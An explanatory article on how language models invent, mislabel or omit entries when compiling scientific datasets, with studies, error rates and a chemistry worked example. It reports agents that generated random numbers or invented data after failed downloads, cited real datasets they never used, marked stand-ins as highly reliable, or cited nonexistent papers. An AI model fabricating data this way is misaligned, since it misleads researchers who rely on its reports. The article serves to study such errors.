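# Invented and mislabelled entries in scientific datasets compiled by language models, and the work of checking them

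## How language models are used to compile scientific data

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast body of text, that writes text in reply to a request. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Since about 2023, researchers have used them to compile scientific data by collecting results from papers, reports and databases into one table. This is much faster than doing the work by hand. But some entries in the finished table may describe things that don't exist, some may attach a real number to the wrong thing, and others may be missing.

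Each row of such a table is an entry, a record of one measurement, study, object or event. Each column is a field, such as temperature, species or sample size, and one field of one entry is a cell. A careful compiler also records the provenance of every value, meaning the document, page and passage it came from and any later processing, such as a conversion from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Without provenance, anyone checking a doubtful number has to search for its source again.

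Systematic reviews in medicine depend on these tables. A review gathers every study on a question and often combines the results statistically, which requires extracting the data first. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) defines data extraction as capturing the key characteristics of studies in structured and standardised form. Chemists and materials scientists look up values in reference databases compiled by experts, but these cover little of the published research. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Kamatchi Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) puts the materials literature at around ten million publications, with only a small fraction of its content in structured form.

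Machine learning has added to the demand for compiled data, because a program that predicts the properties of untested materials has to learn from a table of tested ones. Such tables are scarce, which is why Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, built a pipeline that fills one for concrete. A table can stay in use for years. Tetko, Lowe and Williams (2016), in *The development of models to predict melting and pyrolysis point data*, mined almost 300,000 data points from US patents, and nearly ten years later *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) drew on the same patent collection for training data. Austermeier, Voigt and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Melting Points of Chemicals*, trained their model on a table of 28,645 chemicals, after removing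 duplicates and values labelled as faulty. Any faulty value that such cleaning misses is used to train the model, and the model's users will probably never see the faulty entry.

### Compiling a dataset by hand

The most explicit rules come from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of medical treatments. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) describe the procedure in *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. The team searches for studies and links reports of the same study so that no study counts twice. It designs a form with a question for each field and tries it out on a few articles. At least two people then independently extract the outcome data from every report and compare their answers. Most differences are a slip by one person, and they can usually settle these by discussion. If they can't agree, a third person arbitrates, and if that fails, the team writes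 to the study's authors.

Several smaller rules matter just as much when a model extracts the data. The extractor must fill in every answer, using "not reported" or "cannot tell" where necessary. Where an answer needs judgement, the extractor copies the source's own words next to it. The team collects only the results specified in its protocol, the plan written beforehand. Teams do the work twice because peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely catch an extraction error later.

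Compiling even a short table can take a lot of reading. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) worked from a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. The review's main table covers 40 experimental conditions from 19 papers. To rebuild it, a researcher has to read each paper in full, find the measurements in the text, tables and figures, and reconcile the units. The researcher also has to record the species, temperature, form of the protein, magnesium concentration and method for each binding constant. Many of the papers have brief or incomplete methods sections, and some date from the 1980s.

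A systematic review takes an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (Gong, Bang and Shin, 2026), though data extraction is only one part of that.

### Three ways of putting a model to the task

Suppose a chemist wants the melting points of naphthalene, benzoic acid, and an ester, E, that a single laboratory has made and described once. The example is invented, but the values for naphthalene and benzoic acid are the textbook ones. Paper A reports 80 °C for naphthalene and also mentions anthracene, at 216 °C. Paper B lists benzoic acid, at 122 °C, in a scanned table. Paper C describes the synthesis of E, and one paragraph gives the melting points of both the starting acid, 118 °C, and E, 64 °C.

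The chemist can ask the model for the melting points without supplying any sources. The model then answers from what it retained from training. Naphthalene and benzoic acid appear in many texts, so it is likely to answer 80 °C and 122 °C. Compound E may not have appeared at all. The model may reply that it has no value for E, or it may write 71 °C, because it produces probable text whether or not that text is based on a fact. If the chemist asks for a reference, the model produces that from its training too.

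When a language model gives a value from memory, the value may be an estimate rather than a measurement it has memorized. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families by giving them the structures of molecules and asking for their properties, at first without examples. For solubility in water, the largest models' answers correlated with the laboratory values at about 0.85 to 0.9. The study found no evidence that the models were retrieving the published values verbatim, so they were more likely estimating. For the computed energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, the correlation was around zero for every model but one. A good estimate can be useful, but if it is entered in a table of measurements, readers can't tell it from a measured value.

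Some researchers have built whole databases from a model's memory. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes asking a model for facts about one entity, then for facts about the entities named in its answers, and so on. This produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. Human judges checked a sample of 200 statements against the web and found 94.5% true and 2% false. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool that lets anyone do the same for any topic. However, the model picks which facts to state in this procedure, and a chemist who needs E cannot let it pick naphthalene instead. The database records a provenance for each statement, but this consists only of the model's own earlier statements and decisions, not source documents.

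In the second arrangement, the chemist supplies papers A, B and C and the column headings. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called SCILIRE. It converts the PDFs into machine-readable text, using character recognition on scanned pages, and builds a request to the model from the headings. The model writes the entries, several per paper where necessary. The software compares each cell with the paper's text by approximate matching and shows how strong the match is. The researcher can also call up the three paragraphs most likely to support the value. The system uses corrections as examples for later papers.

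The model here receives only the text that the software extracted from the papers, which may be less than the papers contain. If the conversion garbles the scanned table in paper B, the model never receives the value for benzoic acid. Paper C converts cleanly but has two melting points in one paragraph, and the model may take the wrong one.

The chemist can also leave the search to the model. A deep research agent finds sources by itself, reads them and compiles an answer. In *WideSearch* (2025), a standard test for these agents, the agent receives a question and a list of columns, and has to work out which entries belong in the table and fill every cell from the live web. Paper B may be behind a paywall, and the agent may name a paper from memory without having opened it. Romanov and colleagues tried both arrangements on the calcium table. They first gave seven models the 18 papers they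 could obtain, then sent seven agents to find the literature. Searching was much harder, and two of the agents cited papers that do not exist.

### Naming and counting the errors

Suppose the agent returns four entries for the chemist's three compounds. The last line of the table is the entry it failed to return.

| Compound | Melting point | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 80 °C | Paper A | Right |
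| Ester E | 118 °C | Paper C | Mislabelled: the value belongs to the starting acid |
| Naphthalene | 79 °C | Paper D | Invented: there is no paper D |
| Anthracene | 216 °C | Paper A | Surplus: true, but nobody asked for it |
| Benzoic acid | 122 °C | Paper B | Omission: absent from the agent's table |

A hallucinated entry is one that a model states as fact and that no source supports. The term also covers a single cell, such as the 71 °C for E in the answer from memory, where the compound is real but the number has no basis. An entry is invented if the object, study or measurement does not exist, as with the entry from paper D. A mislabelled entry holds real information attached to the wrong object, condition, category or source. It is harder to spot than an invented one, because anyone who searches paper C for "118 °C" will find it. An omission is an entry that the sources support but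 the dataset lacks. A surplus entry is in the source but does not answer the question.

To score the agent, the chemist needs a reference standard, a set of correct answers that experts have usually compiled. In this case it has three entries. Precision is the share of returned entries that are right, and recall is the share of the entries that should be there that the agent returned:

- precision = 1 right entry ÷ 4 returned = 25%
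- recall = 1 right entry ÷ 3 expected = 33%

Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The agent's table has an F1 score of 2/7, or about 29%.

These figures depend on what is counted. If the chemist sets the anthracene entry aside as harmless, precision rises to one in three. Romanov and colleagues counted such extra entries separately from their accuracy score, so a model could score well and still leave a researcher with many of them to sort through.

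The unit of counting matters even more. The agent's entry for E has the right compound and paper, and only one of its three cells is wrong. Counted by cell, with every cell scored as wrong in the two entries that match nothing in the reference standard, the agent got 5 cells right, out of 12 returned and 9 expected. For the same table, precision is then 42% (5/12) and recall is 56% (5/9). *Web2BigTable* (2026), which describes a group of cooperating agents that build tables from the web, reports scores by entry and by cell, and also a success rate under which one wrong cell fails the whole table. The gap can be wide in practice. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from a Korean test of web agents, with an F1 of 92.8 for finding the members of a set and 53.7 for getting their whole rows right. The stricter count is usually the relevant one for scientific data, because a melting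 point listed under the wrong compound is useless.

Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues argue that low precision may be worse than low recall, because a wrong entry goes unnoticed until someone checks it independently. This is a fair view for a large database, where one more value makes little difference. It is less clearly right for a systematic review, where a missing trial can change the combined result and leaves no entry to check.

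### From marking text to writing it

Automatic extraction is older than language models. When Tetko and colleagues mined the patents, their software used a hand-written grammar to find an expression such as "m.p." or "melting point", followed by an optional qualifier such as "approximately" and then a value or a range. A second program linked the temperature to a chemical name close by. The team kept the original wording and the paragraph number so that each value could be traced to its place in the patent. Entries could still be mislabelled, because when a melting point came at the end of a paragraph with no compound beside it, the program assumed that it belonged to the compound whose synthesis the paragraph described.

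In medicine, most of the tools covered in the Cochrane chapter by Li and colleagues only highlighted sentences that might contain the needed information, and a person still filled in the data collection form.

Hand-written rules tend to fail outside the field they were written for. Kamatchi Sundaram and colleagues cite ChemDataExtractor, a widely used rule-based program, whose precision fell from 90% to 66% when researchers applied rules tuned on organic chemistry to magnetic materials. The next generation, models of the BERT family, learned from labelled examples to tag the words of a text. They handled varied phrasing better, but each new kind of field required new labelled examples and more training. With a generative model, the kind behind today's chatbots, the researcher only has to change the request.

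Generative models made extracted data harder to trace to its source. A BERT-style model labels particular words in the text, so its answer includes their position. A generative model writes new text, and Štulc and Drchal (2026) point out in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* that the passage it returns may be absent from the source or occur there several times. If a paper mentions 80 °C twice, once for naphthalene and once for a drying oven, the returned text doesn't show which one the model picked. Schmidt and colleagues, who reviewed 117 publications on extraction from clinical studies, also noticed that the reporting of results got worse with the arrival of language models, especially for figures such as recall.

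Štulc and Drchal restore the link by making the model copy out the whole input and insert tags around the passages it selects. At every step, their software blocks any text that would neither continue the original nor form a valid tag. The copy was exact in all but 0.022% of 255,312 runs, while a rival method that prompts for context instead lost 8.5% of its passages. Tagging this way guarantees a passage's position, but the model still chooses which passages to tag and how to label them. In paper C, the model could put a tag exactly around "118 °C" and still label it as the melting point of E.

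## The ways an entry can be false, and how each arises

When a model has no value to copy, it may make one up, producing a hallucinated entry. It may also produce a mislabelled entry by copying the wrong value from the right document.

Many of the real cases below come from climate science. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four AI systems that their group built between 2023 and 2026. The group is based mainly at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, and its systems search data archives, run analyses and answer questions about the climate. Each incident left a trace, such as a session log or a correction to the code. The incidents show how errors happen but not how often, because the group did not collect them as a sample.

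### Blanks filled from memory

A request for a table usually implies that every cell should be filled, and a model can always write something plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, in the form DD-MM and only if it knew. Three attempts gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The required format made the errors harder to notice because each answer looked like a valid date.

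The same thing happened in a working system. ClimSight, one of the four systems in the catalogue, answers questions about the climate of a particular place. In one session the data extraction failed and left the table of climate variables empty. The model still wrote a fluent final answer, and nothing warned the user that the answer was not based on any climate data. The developers found out only by reading the session log.

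Names and references are just as easy to make up. When the group's research agent lacked the exact code for a climate model or a simulation in the archive, it often made up a plausible one. In a literature review by the same agent, 7 of the 21 DOIs (permanent identifiers of publications) it cited had never appeared in its search results. Some of these 7 had formatting faults typical of text recalled from training. A DOI recalled from memory may be real, but the agent could not have read the publication in that session.

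### Why training and scoring reward a guess

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage alone leads to false statements, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof relies on the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

Let E be the number of plausible but false statements on some subject, and V the number of valid ones, counting "I don't know" as valid. The model gives every statement a probability. Suppose we use it as a judge that accepts any statement with a probability above 1/E. We test the judge on a mixture, half taken from the true training text and half picked evenly from the false statements. The theorem is then:

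- share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share the judge gets wrong − V/E − δ

The judge can accept a false statement because the model gives it a probability above 1/E, more than twice the statement's 1/(2E) share of the test. It can also reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. After pretraining, the total probability the model gives to rejected statements roughly matches their share of the training text, and δ is the remaining mismatch. The valid statements among them can take up at most V/E of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

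A question about a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text never gives the birthday, no pattern separates the right date from the others, and the judge has to fail. Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing, which implies that the more things appear only once in a sample, the more there are that do not appear at all.

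Capital cities appear thousands of times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Many of the values that scientists want compiled, such as the melting point of ester E in the chemist's example, appear rarely, as most people's birthdays do, because one group measured them and one paper reported them.

This explanation fits references less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, points out that publications are mentioned repeatedly, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect many invented references, yet they are a prominent kind of hallucination. The paper suggests that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does.

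After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a very poor guess scores better than a blank. If 71 °C has a 5% chance of being right for ester E, entering it scores 0.05 points on average, while "not reported" scores nothing.

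If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and the guess of 71 °C has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95 × 9, or about −8.5 points. Nine of the ten widely used tests in the study gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses by abstaining when it is uncertain. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of the time, then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, abstaining cut wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but a ranking by accuracy would still place the abstaining version lower, because its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The error rates are calculated from the model's scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong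 answer (0.43 before and 0.52 after).

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing comes from developers who chased accuracy scores. One of the other explanations is training on human preferences, in which people choose between answers and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer fluent, confident answers, so a plausible fabrication can be rated above an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training has reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions. Some wrong answers are also not guesses, since models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Rewarding blank answers is unlikely to prevent these errors, because the model may give the wrong answer a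 high probability.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that looks up a fixed list of facts, does simple sums and otherwise writes "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The two claims are compatible if "I don't know", or a blank entry, counts as a failure in the first but not in the second. Someone building a dataset has good reason to distinguish blanks from false values, because a false value can be mistaken for data, while a blank is at worst an omission.

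Models often carry a usable signal that an answer is missing. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) just before they wrote their first word. They compared each model's score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of a reply like "I don't know". Some questions had no known answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer or with a supporting document removed, much as when a paper doesn't report a value. The gap between the two scores ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. Earlier parts of the network pushed towards an answer, and later parts pushed back, often too weakly.

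Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Their four models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four would still have scored higher by never answering. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the idea on 12 versions of four small open models. Under a rule requiring 75% confidence, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

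For the models Moon tested, permission to leave a blank mattered far more than the stated level of confidence. When Moon forced them to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so they must have withheld many correct answers when they abstained 91% of the time. Moon's questions tested memory, and a model given the paper may behave differently. But the result supports the old Cochrane rule that a form should offer "not reported" as an answer, and it suggests that a builder who adds this option should then check for omissions.

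### Made-up numbers after a failed download

An agent that can write and run programs has more ways to fill a gap. When a download failed, agents in two of the four systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe generated random numbers and stored them in variables named after climate model output. In another case, every route to an archive failed, the last at a page that required a person to pay, and the agent invented the data it could not download. A person noticed this when reading the final response.

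One likely reason is that programmers often use random numbers as placeholders while they test a script. This lets the script run to the end without an error and gives the agent a result to report. Later steps can turn the random numbers into averages and charts that look no different from real ones.

Invented data can also cite a real source. During early development, agents produced stand-in climate averages and lookup tables, marked them as highly reliable, and cited real datasets that they had not used. Checking only that the cited datasets existed would not have caught these entries.

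A broken tool can also produce a false blank. A software change disabled ClimSight's literature search, but the system recorded each crash as a search that had found no relevant documents. The developers later found 28 identical errors in the logs. Similarly, a query returned no recorded disasters for a city prone to storm surges, because the source covered the location poorly. In a dataset, this kind of error puts "none" or a zero in a cell that should read "unknown".

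### Invented values that agree with each other

Invented values can be hard to recognise from the dataset alone. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether whales strand where the Earth's magnetic field misleads them, and asks an agent for the field's strength at a list of sites. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The agent is supposed to take the values from an online calculator run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

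If an agent's browser tool fails when it tries to retrieve data from NOAA, the model has nothing to copy. It can then invent plausible values and still cite NOAA as their source.

The researcher doesn't know this, and first checks whether the stored numbers fit together. Two of the field values differ by 305.3 nanotesla (nT), the unit for magnetic fields of this size. The dataset also holds a gradient, the change in the field per kilometre, of 20.35 nT/km. Whether these agree depends on how far apart the two points are:

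| Assumed distance | Gradient from the stored values | Stored gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 305.3 ÷ 10 = 30.53 nT/km | 20.35 nT/km |
| 15 km | 305.3 ÷ 15 = 20.35 nT/km | 20.35 nT/km |

The stored gradient is wrong by a third for a distance of 10 km, but right to the last digit for 15 km. If the dataset doesn't state the distance, this test can't show whether the values are false.

Comparing the stored values with the real field does settle it. If NOAA's calculator gives 56,270 nT for one of the sites and the stored value is off by 3,700 nT, the error is about 6.6%. That error is 12 times the difference between the two stored values, so a gradient calculated from them is meaningless, even though 6.6% may seem tolerable for a single reading.

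A small mistake in a site's location is unlikely to explain such an error. The field rises from roughly 25,000 nT near the equator to 65,000 nT near the poles, about 10,000 km away, an average of 4 nT/km. Moving a site by 100 km would therefore change the field by about 400 nT, a ninth of the error. Local rocks can make the field change faster, but a gap this large suggests that the values never came from NOAA's calculator.

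A model that makes up two field values can also make up a gradient that fits them, so agreement among the numbers in a dataset is weak evidence that any of them is true. Looking up a single value independently can provide stronger evidence.

### False precision

The digits in a model's output, such as the four in the invented gradient of 20.35 nT/km, may reflect only how such numbers usually look, but readers tend to take them as a sign of careful measurement. One ClimSight response to a user included the statement that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", though none of the data supplied to the model contained a distance to the coast. The figure was roughly right, but it came from the model's training, and nothing distinguished it from the measured values around it.

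Scoring probably also encourages this. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". The honest answer earns no credit on a test that accepts only exact dates, and it can't be entered in a numeric field in a table.

A value that was calculated rather than invented can also be falsely precise. Another of the group's systems estimated the frequency of droughts at 0.30 a year and printed the value to three decimals. It used one run from each of three climate models, averaged over a wide area and not corrected for known biases. The value was the same for both emission scenarios, and the drying was slightly stronger in the scenario with lower emissions. Kuznetsov and colleagues take this as a sign that the figure was noise. The method was not accurate enough to justify the extra decimals.

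### Real values attached to the wrong thing

A model can mislabel an entry even when it has the right paper and every tool works. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an agent, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model, that reviews papers submitted to AI conferences. The agent reads a manuscript section by section and logs claims, questions and notes, which it cites in its review. Two experienced reviewers compared 172 log entries, from reviews of 30 papers, with the manuscripts and found that 22 (12.8%) misrepresented the paper.

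One common error was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table. About 60% of these misreadings occurred in complex tables, where headers have several levels or span several columns. In the other common error, the agent recorded the right numbers but added an explanation that the manuscript never gave. Most errors arose when the agent read the paper. It made few mistakes in using its log, and 98.3% of the points in the reviews were properly supported by the entries they cited.

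Spanning headers cause difficulty when a table is converted to plain text. Suppose a table in paper A has the header "Melting point (°C)" over two columns, "crude" and "purified", followed by a column for the boiling point. After conversion, the row for naphthalene may read "naphthalene 77 80 218". The header "Melting point" appears once, above two numbers, and the model has to work out which number belongs to which column. If it picks 77 °C, the entry is a real melting point of naphthalene from the right paper, but for a sample that was still impure.

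Papers also quote many results from earlier studies in their introductions, discussions and comparison tables. Paper A might say that its value of 80 °C "agrees with the 79 °C found previously". A model that extracts the 79 °C credits paper A with somebody else's measurement. A search of paper A will still find the value, as with the 118 °C from paper C. If the dataset also includes the earlier paper, the same measurement counts twice, and the second copy looks like independent confirmation of the first.

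When an agent searches for data, it can attach a whole dataset to the wrong request. The systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe returned a Greenland ice core when someone asked for an Antarctic one, and good records from 2006 when someone asked for ocean measurements from 2019. Asked for underwater sound recordings from the Pacific, the system correctly searched for the specialist term, "passive acoustic monitoring", but 26 of the 28 datasets it found came from the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica. In each case the search matched the subject but missed the place or the date. The mistakes were harder to notice because the results looked like an expert's choice.

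Ordinary programming faults caused some of the longest-lived errors. To save time, one system kept copies of downloaded files, but it labelled them by variable, year and area and not by month. After someone requested June to August, a later request for the whole year returned only those three months. Another fault arose because user requests gave western longitudes as negative numbers, while the data grid ran from 0 to 360 degrees. The program chose the nearest grid value, which was close to 0, so a query for New York would have returned temperatures from eastern Spain. This fault lasted about 14 months without ever crashing the program.

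These last two faults would have misled a person using the same software, though a person might have questioned the results. In ClimSight, a biodiversity search sent latitude and longitude in the wrong order for more than two years, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the world. One list for an inland garden included a deep-sea fish, and the model wrote that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". Such answers repeatedly passed casual review until someone inspected the code.

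## Error rates when the source documents are supplied

Giving a model the right papers removes some of these errors, because the model no longer has to search for papers or fill the gap left by a failed download. In their calcium experiment, Romanov and colleagues measured the errors that remain. They gave the seven models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and four from Chinese companies) the 18 articles on calcium and troponin C one at a time, with a detailed prompt by an expert, and repeated every extraction five times. They used all the models through an ordinary web browser, as most researchers do.

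The reference standard had 39 entries with seven fields each, so each run had 273 cells to fill. Two fields were constants for binding strength, K and Kd, and the other five were details of the experiment, such as the temperature and the troponin preparation. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the cells right, or all but about 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 91.4% and Opus 4.7 with 90.6%, while the other four models ranged from 82.5% (Kimi K2.6) to 89.7% (GLM-5.1). These are averages over five runs, and some models' results varied widely from one to the next.

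### Right numbers, wrong context

The models found the two constants correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but named the right troponin preparation in only 80.7%. The preparation is the form in which the protein was measured, for instance in a muscle fibre stripped of its membrane, and an entry that gets it wrong is mislabelled even if the constant is correct.

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Romanov and colleagues matched the models' entries to the expected ones by their constants, and a model that failed to find the constants lost all seven cells of that entry. An entry with a badly wrong constant would therefore tend to count as missing rather than wrong. Accuracy on the constants was lower in the study's ranking of models, averaging 97.1% for the three leaders and 93.0% for the other four, probably because that ranking includes the missed entries, but the preparation was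 still clearly harder than the constants.

Three papers accounted for many of the errors. Opus 4.7 scored 0% on a 1987 paper by Hofmann and Fuchs, while Kimi K2.6, the weakest model overall, scored 94.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% on another 1987 paper, by Pan and Solaro, while GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Every model made errors on a 1997 paper by Parsons and colleagues, with scores between 60.0% and 82.9%. To fill the table from these papers, a model had to separate measurements at different magnesium concentrations, work out from the methods section how each was made, and sometimes calculate a constant that was not in any table.

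Some of the hardest papers reported the same constant by two methods. Others gave in the text the value that the experts had used, but listed different values in the tables, some of them contradictory. Two papers existed only as scanned images, and character recognition garbled the exponents. Reading an exponent of 6 as 5 makes a constant ten times too small. The vocabulary of the 1980s also caused errors, especially for Opus 4.7, which followed the prompt's wording very literally.

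The models also returned many surplus entries. The last column of the table below shows what happens to precision if they count as wrong.

| Model | Cells right | Expected entries found | Surplus entries per expected entry | Precision by entry, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 99.5% | 2.7 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 95.4% | 1.9 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.5% | 89.2% | 3.6 | 20% |

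For 39 expected entries, GPT-5.5 returned about 105 others that a researcher would have to recognise and delete.

The result also depends on the expert's prompt. When the models wrote their own prompts and applied them to eight of the articles, every model did worse, with GPT-5.5 falling from 95.6% to 90.3%. Scores for the measurement method fell most, by 27.5 percentage points on average. This suggests that the expert's prompt had explained how to recognise each method, which someone new to the subject could hardly have done.

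### Results from other subjects

Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, ran a similar test on 43 psychology papers. In the studies these papers cover, people answer questions repeatedly in daily life, often about their moods or symptoms, and researchers analyse the answers as a network. Five models from 2025 and early 2026 had to find 18 facts about each paper, such as the sample size, the software and whether the authors had registered their plans. They were told to write "check" when unsure. Claude 4.6 Opus did best, with 91.3% right, 7.3% wrong and 1.4% marked "check". GPT-5 mini did worst, with 79.6% right.

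The UK's public health agency reported much lower figures. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3-70B, an open model from 2024, on 24 studies of measures against COVID-19. Only 42% of the 173 cells were free of errors. Another 28% had minor errors, 21% had major ones, and 4.6% lacked data the article contained. The remaining cells mostly concerned facts the article did not state outright. The reviewers found two hallucinated cells (1.2%).

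The model was old, but it also had less text to draw on. For each question, a search program picked out the passages that looked relevant and gave the model only those. Some of the errors may therefore have come from the search program.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted data from 36 trials for a Japanese sepsis treatment guideline. The tests date from May and June 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For background information, such as who took part, the models got between 81.6% and 92.4% of cells right. For outcomes, such as the number of deaths, the range was 27.8% to 80.7%, so even the best model got about one cell in five wrong.

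Its count of error types is still useful. In the first session with the standard prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet made 31 errors in 208 outcome cells. In 26 of them it left out a value that the source paper contained, and in two it fabricated one. Fabrications were 6% of the errors but only 1% of the cells. These percentages are easy to confuse, and the first rises when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds, even if it fabricates just as often.

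More recent models also seldom invent data when they are given the paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on papers about microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, while smaller versions of them produced a few, mostly by misreading methods. Omissions were more common in all the models. Finding no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

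In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) examined errors by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from medical reviews and attributed 298 discrepancies to the models. In 138 of these, the model had missed a row or written "not reported" for a value that the paper stated. The other 160 mostly involved real values from the wrong treatment group, time point, set of patients or total. The classification has no category for invented values, so the reviewers must have put any such values in another category.

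DNA probes, short strands of DNA that bind to a matching sequence, are a partial exception. Papers print them as strings of letters. Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, tested nine models on an artificial article containing 100 probes. Several models returned many sequences that were not in the article, but most of these were real sequences in which the model had dropped or replaced letters or misread a shorthand for repeated sections. The models also tended to skip or alter sequences in lower-case letters.

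A distorted copy is still a hallucinated cell, since no source supports it, and a probe with a wrong letter is a different molecule. The harm can be large. When Serdiukov and colleagues ran their own system, which uses a model small enough for a single graphics card, it extracted about 1,500 sequences, of which only 208 passed the automatic checks. They conclude that models write either a correct sequence or nonsense, which seems inconsistent with the near-copies in their own test. Many of the failures could be repaired, however, because a damaged sequence can often be matched to the original in the paper.

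### Why the percentages cannot be compared

These figures don't show that models handle calcium binding better than psychology, or psychology much better than public health, because each team chose different questions, marked the answers differently and used a different kind of reference standard.

A model's extraction score can depend heavily on which fields it is asked to fill. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, objects to a trial that reported perfect extraction by OpenAI's o3 model. The model had read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled seven fields, including the file name, theme, time and place. All seven could be filled from the abstract, and none required a quantitative result.

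Accuracy also depends on how a study counts blanks. In the psychology study, GPT-5 mini scored 79.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 88.7%, but they gave wrong answers about equally often (9.3% and 8.8%). GPT-5 mini answered "check" far more often, in 11.0% of cells. Without those cells its accuracy is 89.5%, close to GPT-5.2's 91.0%. If a dataset's builder looks up every "check" by hand, the two models differ more in how much work they leave than in how reliable they are. Romanov and colleagues penalized gaps much more heavily, since one missed entry counted against the model in seven cells.

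How strictly answers are marked can change a result even more. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 52 papers from five disciplines. One set of questions asked for each study's population together with its sample size, its location or both. The same answers had an average F1 score of 20.7 when only exact matches counted, 42.7 when answers with extra detail also counted, and 71.3 when less detailed answers did too. Under the most lenient marking, for example, "children" counted as correct where the reference standard had "children aged 5–18 years".

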